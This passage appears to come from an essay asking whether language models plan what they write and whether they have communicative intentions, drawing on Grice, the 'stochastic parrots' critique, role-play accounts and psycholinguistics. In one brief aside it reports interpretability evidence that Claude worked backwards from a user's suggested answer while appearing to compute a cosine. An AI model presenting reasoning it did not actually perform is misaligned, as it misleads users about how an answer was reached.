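The change reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 8.08 to 7.78. The evidence about drift comes from only two prompts. In one, "The bat flew out of the cave and hit the", the ordinary model wrote "ground" and began describing Batman, while the modified model continued with the animal. The modified model also had an extra trained network, which could explain part of its lower perplexity. Fofadiya found that strong gating made repetition more likely under greedy decoding. Twenty tokens is only about 15 words, so this is at most a plan for a sentence.

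Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, trained a model that compresses each finished sentence into a single list of numbers and stores it in memory. When processing later sentences, the model can attend to the last 40 of these lists, but not to the original tokens. Even the early layers can use the lists, which loosens the usual limit on passing results from later layers back to earlier ones. Perplexity was 2% to 4% lower than for a comparable GPT-2, but the models had only 85 million weights and at most 50 million tokens of training text.

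This memory summarises only what the model has already written. By contrast, the Large Concept Model, which Borazjanizadeh and McClelland discuss as related work, predicts a numerical representation of the next sentence and then turns it into words. It uses SONAR for these representations, the same system that Pochinkov and colleagues used to decode paragraphs.

The Intern-NCP Team in Shanghai ran a much larger test. Their model, described in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), has 8.9 billion weights and was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. It averages the hidden states of every four tokens into a "concept", predicts the next concept, and uses that prediction to help choose the tokens. After the first stage of training, its average score on standard tests was 2.45 points higher than that of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model trained on the same data. After the second stage, the lead was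 0.59 points.

The new model was also larger than OLMo-3-7B. In a shorter comparison, an ordinary model of the same size had a slightly lower training error but needed about 18% more computation. Predicting concepts therefore seems to make training more efficient, but this is little evidence of better long-range planning, because a concept covers about three words and the standard tests were mostly on knowledge, maths, code and short questions.

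Text-diffusion models such as DiffusionGemma refine a whole block of tokens at a time, so the beginning of a block can change to suit its end. But if a model finishes one block before starting the next, and an essay spans many blocks, the introduction is still fixed before the model writes the conclusion.

### If an outline helps, was there no plan before?

A model that writes a better essay with an outline may still have had a plan of its own. People use outlines too, and they usually have something in mind before they write one. The model's internal plan might be too vague, or the model might be unable to retrieve it several pages later. The outline could also help for reasons unrelated to planning. It gives the model more computation before the essay begins, and it makes the text look like the work of an organised writer, whom the model may then imitate.

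The opposite result is just as ambiguous. If thinking first hardly improves a text, as Liu and colleagues found, the model's internal plan may already have been good enough, the task may not have needed a plan, or the model may have made poor use of what it wrote while thinking.

The model also writes the outline one token at a time, without an earlier outline to follow, and the first line still has to fit the last. A good outline therefore shows that the model can organise an argument when the whole argument fits into a few lines. This may require some planning in the hidden states, but a model could also do it largely by following a pattern learned in training, because outlines of opinion essays are much alike.

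An outline also doesn't necessarily record a plan the model already had. The chat models Dong and colleagues tested were poor at forecasting their own answers, and a model might settle on a dress code only when it happens to sample the words "dress code" while writing the outline. The model can then attend to those words as it writes each later paragraph, so they can guide the essay even if it had no such conclusion in mind when it began.

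## Does having a plan mean having something to say?

Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" before it wrote its line about hunger, but that doesn't mean it had anything to say about rabbits. A critic can accept the results of every experiment on internal plans and still think, as Sorber did of GPT-3, that a language model has no point to make.

In his 1957 article *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice described what might be missing. On his account, a speaker who means something wants to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief. The speaker also wants the audience to recognise this aim, and to respond partly because they recognise it. This combination of aims is a communicative intention. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene may want the detective to believe that the man is guilty, but they haven't told the detective anything, and the trick fails if the detective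 recognises their aim. Someone who says "He did it" wants the detective to recognise their aim.

Whether a text means anything is a separate question from whether its writer has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine a person who speaks no French but pronounces French sentences aloud. One can ask whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but the person has beliefs and desires either way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the two questions are linked, because only a speaker's intention determines which conventions apply to a word on a given occasion. But when a doctor names the wrong drug by mistake, the nurse still understands the words, even though the doctor didn't mean them. So an essay could be intelligible even if its writer meant nothing by it.

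### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known argument that models lack communicative intentions in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They wrote that a model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent", in any model of the world, or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They called such a model a stochastic parrot, a system that haphazardly stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how likely they are to combine. Readers find the result coherent because they are used to inferring a speaker's beliefs and intentions, and do so even when there is no speaker.

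Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) sets out the underlying definition, from earlier work with Alexander Koller:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$, meaning, is a set of pairs that each match an expression with an intent. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, but a model trained on text receives only $E$.

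This shows that nobody gave the model the intents, but a model can work out things its training data never states. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. A probe could read from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those states changed the moves the model produced. The premise about training is also weaker for chatbots than for GPT-3, because companies now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. An answer's effect on a reader therefore matters in training.

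There is some evidence that models also represent the reader's state of mind. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained linear probes to tell whether a person sharing something with a model wanted it recognised or evaluated. Someone showing off a finished project, for example, may not want a critique. The probes worked in all six models tested, including versions without assistant training, yet three of the six tended to respond to the literal message. By Bender's definition, these models recovered a small part of an intent. But distinguishing two kinds of request is far from having a full model of a reader, and it doesn't show that a language model wants to change what the reader thinks.

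Internal plans are evidence against the word "haphazardly", since a model that writes "like a" to prepare for "rabbit" isn't stitching text together at random, but they aren't evidence against the claim about intent. Bender, Gebru and colleagues discussed a similar case in a footnote about systems that steer a model's output towards a chosen topic or style. They wrote that such control isn't communicative intent, and that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. They could treat an internal plan as another form of control.

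Accountability is a poor test of intention, though. An anonymous pamphleteer is accountable to nobody but still wants to persuade, and a newspaper is accountable for misprints that nobody intended.

A common retort is that people are stochastic parrots too. Bender calls this dehumanising, because whoever says it is aware of their own agency while casting doubt on someone else's. That may be a good reason not to make the retort, but it doesn't explain how to recognise agency from the outside. Goldstein and Levinstein argue more narrowly that people also learn by picking up statistical patterns, so learning this way can't by itself rule out understanding. Bender has since complained, in a 2026 post called *Stochastic Parrots*, that the phrase spread further than the paper. The slogan is easier to refute than the claim about intent.

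### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a different reason not to take a chatbot's apparent intentions literally. A chatbot's conversation begins with hidden text that describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues as that character might. The character can have beliefs and intentions, as a character in a play can. Shanahan and his colleagues argue that the model has none of its own beneath the roles it plays.

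They add that the model is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which the model is supposed to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. A player who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one each time.

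A long internal plan would undermine this example, but researchers would have to find a state early in the game that represented one object, shaped the yes and no answers, and determined what the model finally named. None of the plans found so far does all of this. At the line break in the carrot couplet, Claude's hidden states represented both "rabbit" and "habit", which is consistent with the view that the model holds several possibilities open at once.

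However, even a complete plan wouldn't refute the role-play view. An actor in a scripted play knows the ending from the first scene but still doesn't mean the lines. Shanahan and colleagues also say they take no stance on whether the model represents the characters internally. They were writing mainly about base models, which haven't had any reinforcement learning, so their account may fit today's assistants less well.

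Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object that role play is a sophisticated mental act. Someone who pretends to answer a question needs a plan to pretend and beliefs about what would make the pretence work, so explaining a model's behaviour as role play replaces simple mental states with more complicated ones. This is not a serious problem for Shanahan and colleagues, because they offer role play as a metaphor, not as a claim that the model pretends on purpose, and they deny that the underlying model has any agency or goals of its own. They concede, however, that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between acting for itself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot".

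### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that having beliefs and intentions requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act on them. They think language models clearly have the representations, but consider it an open question whether the models have the dispositions.

How much an internal plan would add depends on one's theory of mind. Representationalists think a mental state is an internal state with the right content and causal role. For them, experiments in which suppressing "rabbit" changes the line are the right kind of evidence, though a state that guides six words falls short of an intention that guides a person's conduct. Interpretationists think a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, so what goes on inside is not directly relevant. On that view, finding a plan for a whole essay would matter less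 than seeing whether the model sticks to its aim when the prompt is reworded.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different behaviour. Neither reply helps much with drift within a single conversation, where the agent is supposed to be the same throughout.

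Goldstein and Levinstein added a discussion of coding agents to the published version of their paper. These agents often write a list of steps, follow it, run tests and try something else when a step fails, so it is natural to describe them as having beliefs and intentions. But the user sets the goal, each session starts without memories of the last, and the agent's behaviour comes from a patchwork of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether these agents have beliefs and intentions is still an open question.

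### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever think the question is much easier. They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering is a speech act, they argue, and speech acts are actions. Things that act have intentions, and things with intentions have goals. By steps like these, they conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They treat answering questions as strong evidence of a mind, not as the same thing as having one.

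In one set of puzzles about stacking blocks, GPT-3 found a workable plan 1% of the time, while people did so 78% of the time. Cappelen and Dever reply that poor performance doesn't rule out intentions, because nobody doubts that eight-year-olds have them, even though they also contradict themselves, make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation. This is a fair answer to critics who inferred from GPT-3's drift that it had nothing to say.

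They treat internal plans as hardly any evidence for or against a model having an intention. A person might produce everyday sentences by shortcuts and use the rules of grammar only to check and correct them. A brain scan during speech would then miss the rules, even though the person follows them. So failing to find a plan wouldn't show that a model has no intention. Finding one wouldn't be enough to show that it has one, because researchers supply the labels for what they find. In their example, a component of an image recogniser responds most strongly to pictures resembling a dog's snout, but it is people who call those pixels a snout.

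The point about labels is weaker against experiments that intervene on a model's internal states. When researchers suppress the state they have labelled "rabbit" and the word disappears from the poem, the label has at least predicted something. Examining a model's internals can also overturn an inference from its behaviour. An attribution graph showed that Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer when it multiplied a cosine by five, though anyone who saw only the multiplication would have concluded that it had worked out the cosine. Cappelen and Dever accept that evidence can defeat their inferences, so they have reason to take such findings seriously.

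Even if every step of their argument works, it establishes less than Grice requires. An agent that answers a request for an essay presumably intends to answer the request, but that doesn't mean it intends to convince anyone of what the essay argues.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. More experiments on hidden states are therefore unlikely to resolve these disputes, but can establish which abilities the argument is about.

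### An essay against school uniforms

Suppose a user tells a model to argue against school uniforms. "Having a plan" could mean four things here, each more demanding than the last.

The simplest kind of plan is a single word chosen in advance. For example, a model writing "Uniforms are an expense" may already have "expense" active in its hidden states when it chooses "an". Experiments have shown that some models do this. We can't infer anything about the model's position from such a plan, because the same mechanism would produce "Uniforms are an equaliser" in an essay for the other side.

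A represented conclusion would be a state inside the model that stands for the thesis and helps determine which reasons the model gives. If researchers changed that state to "uniforms should be optional", the model should drop the arguments that only work against a ban on choice and find others. Claude's cosine problem is the closest example, though the user supplied the conclusion there, as in the uniforms example.

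A model with a goal should also keep pursuing it despite obstacles. Suppose the user pastes in a study which found that uniforms improved behaviour. A model that only continues the text might start praising uniforms, while one with a goal would question the study's method, or concede the point and rely more on cost. One such recovery could be luck, so the test needs several different obstacles, and the essay should reach the same conclusion each time, using different arguments. In the stock-trading simulation, GPT-5.1 returned to its assigned goal after inheriting a bad transcript, which is some evidence of this kind. The goal need not be hidden, since the instruction stays in the context. Nor does it have to involve a reader, since a chess program pursues checkmate despite every obstacle without telling its opponent anything.

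Grice had in mind an intention to affect a reader. The model would have to aim to change someone's mind and choose its words to do that. It would write differently for a head teacher worried about bullying than for a parent worried about money, though a model could also do that by imitating essays written for each. A better test would be whether the model corrects a reader who mistakes the concession for the thesis, without being asked, as a writer who wanted to be understood would. Researchers would then need to check inside the model whether the correction was caused by a representation of the reader's misunderstanding or just by a habit of clarifying things.

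The assignment also makes it unclear whom the model would be trying to affect. The user asked for the essay and may already agree with it, or may plan to hand it in to a teacher. The most plausible intention to attribute to the model is to give the user a good essay, and that intention is about the user rather than about uniforms.

None of this requires the model to believe the thesis. A student in a debating club argues for whichever side a coin toss assigns, and still wants the judges to follow the argument and find it strong. Goldstein and Levinstein count goals set by a user as a complication. In response to a similar worry, Cappelen and Dever argue that parents instil many of their children's goals, and those goals still belong to the children. They seem right on this point, because a barrister also intends to argue for a conclusion that the client chose. A model that will argue any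 side on request may have no opinion about uniforms, but lacking an opinion is different from lacking a communicative intention, and "nothing to say" can mean either.

### How far ahead do people plan?

The critics' comparison assumes that people know what they are going to say. Willem Levelt's *Speaking* (1989), a standard work on the psychology of speech, describes three processes: preparing a message, finding words and grammar for it, and pronouncing them. All three run at once on different parts of the sentence, so a speaker can be pronouncing the beginning while still looking for the words for the end.

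How much people prepare depends on the circumstances. In a 2002 experiment that Maar and colleagues cite as evidence that people plan ahead, Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets had people solve sums and give the result in sentences such as "The answer is fifty-eight". Without time pressure, people took longer to start speaking when the sums were harder, even though the first three words were always the same and they could have calculated while saying them. When the researchers imposed a deadline, people began sooner, and harder sums now also made the sentence itself take longer to say, because people were doing some of the arithmetic while they talked.

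Having a point neither requires a complete plan for the words nor follows from one. A speaker who begins "The answer is" before working out a sum still has something to say, the result of the sum. Someone reciting French they don't understand may know every sound in advance and have no message. So if a model starts an essay without representing its last paragraph, that alone doesn't show it has nothing to say, just as it wouldn't for a person.

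It would be more telling if the model had no aim at all, even a vague one. In Levelt's account, a speaker starts with an intention and works out the details later. But Flower and Hayes found that writers sometimes replaced their main goal because of what they learned by writing. One of their subjects, an English teacher describing the job for readers of the teenage magazine *Seventeen*, worked through several ideas before deciding to try to change what those readers thought about English.

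A model that reaches its conclusion only by sampling the words "dress code" resembles the teacher in that respect. But the teacher's new goal concerned what the readers believed. Experiments on planning in language models have looked for words, rhymes, events and answers, not for goals about readers' beliefs.
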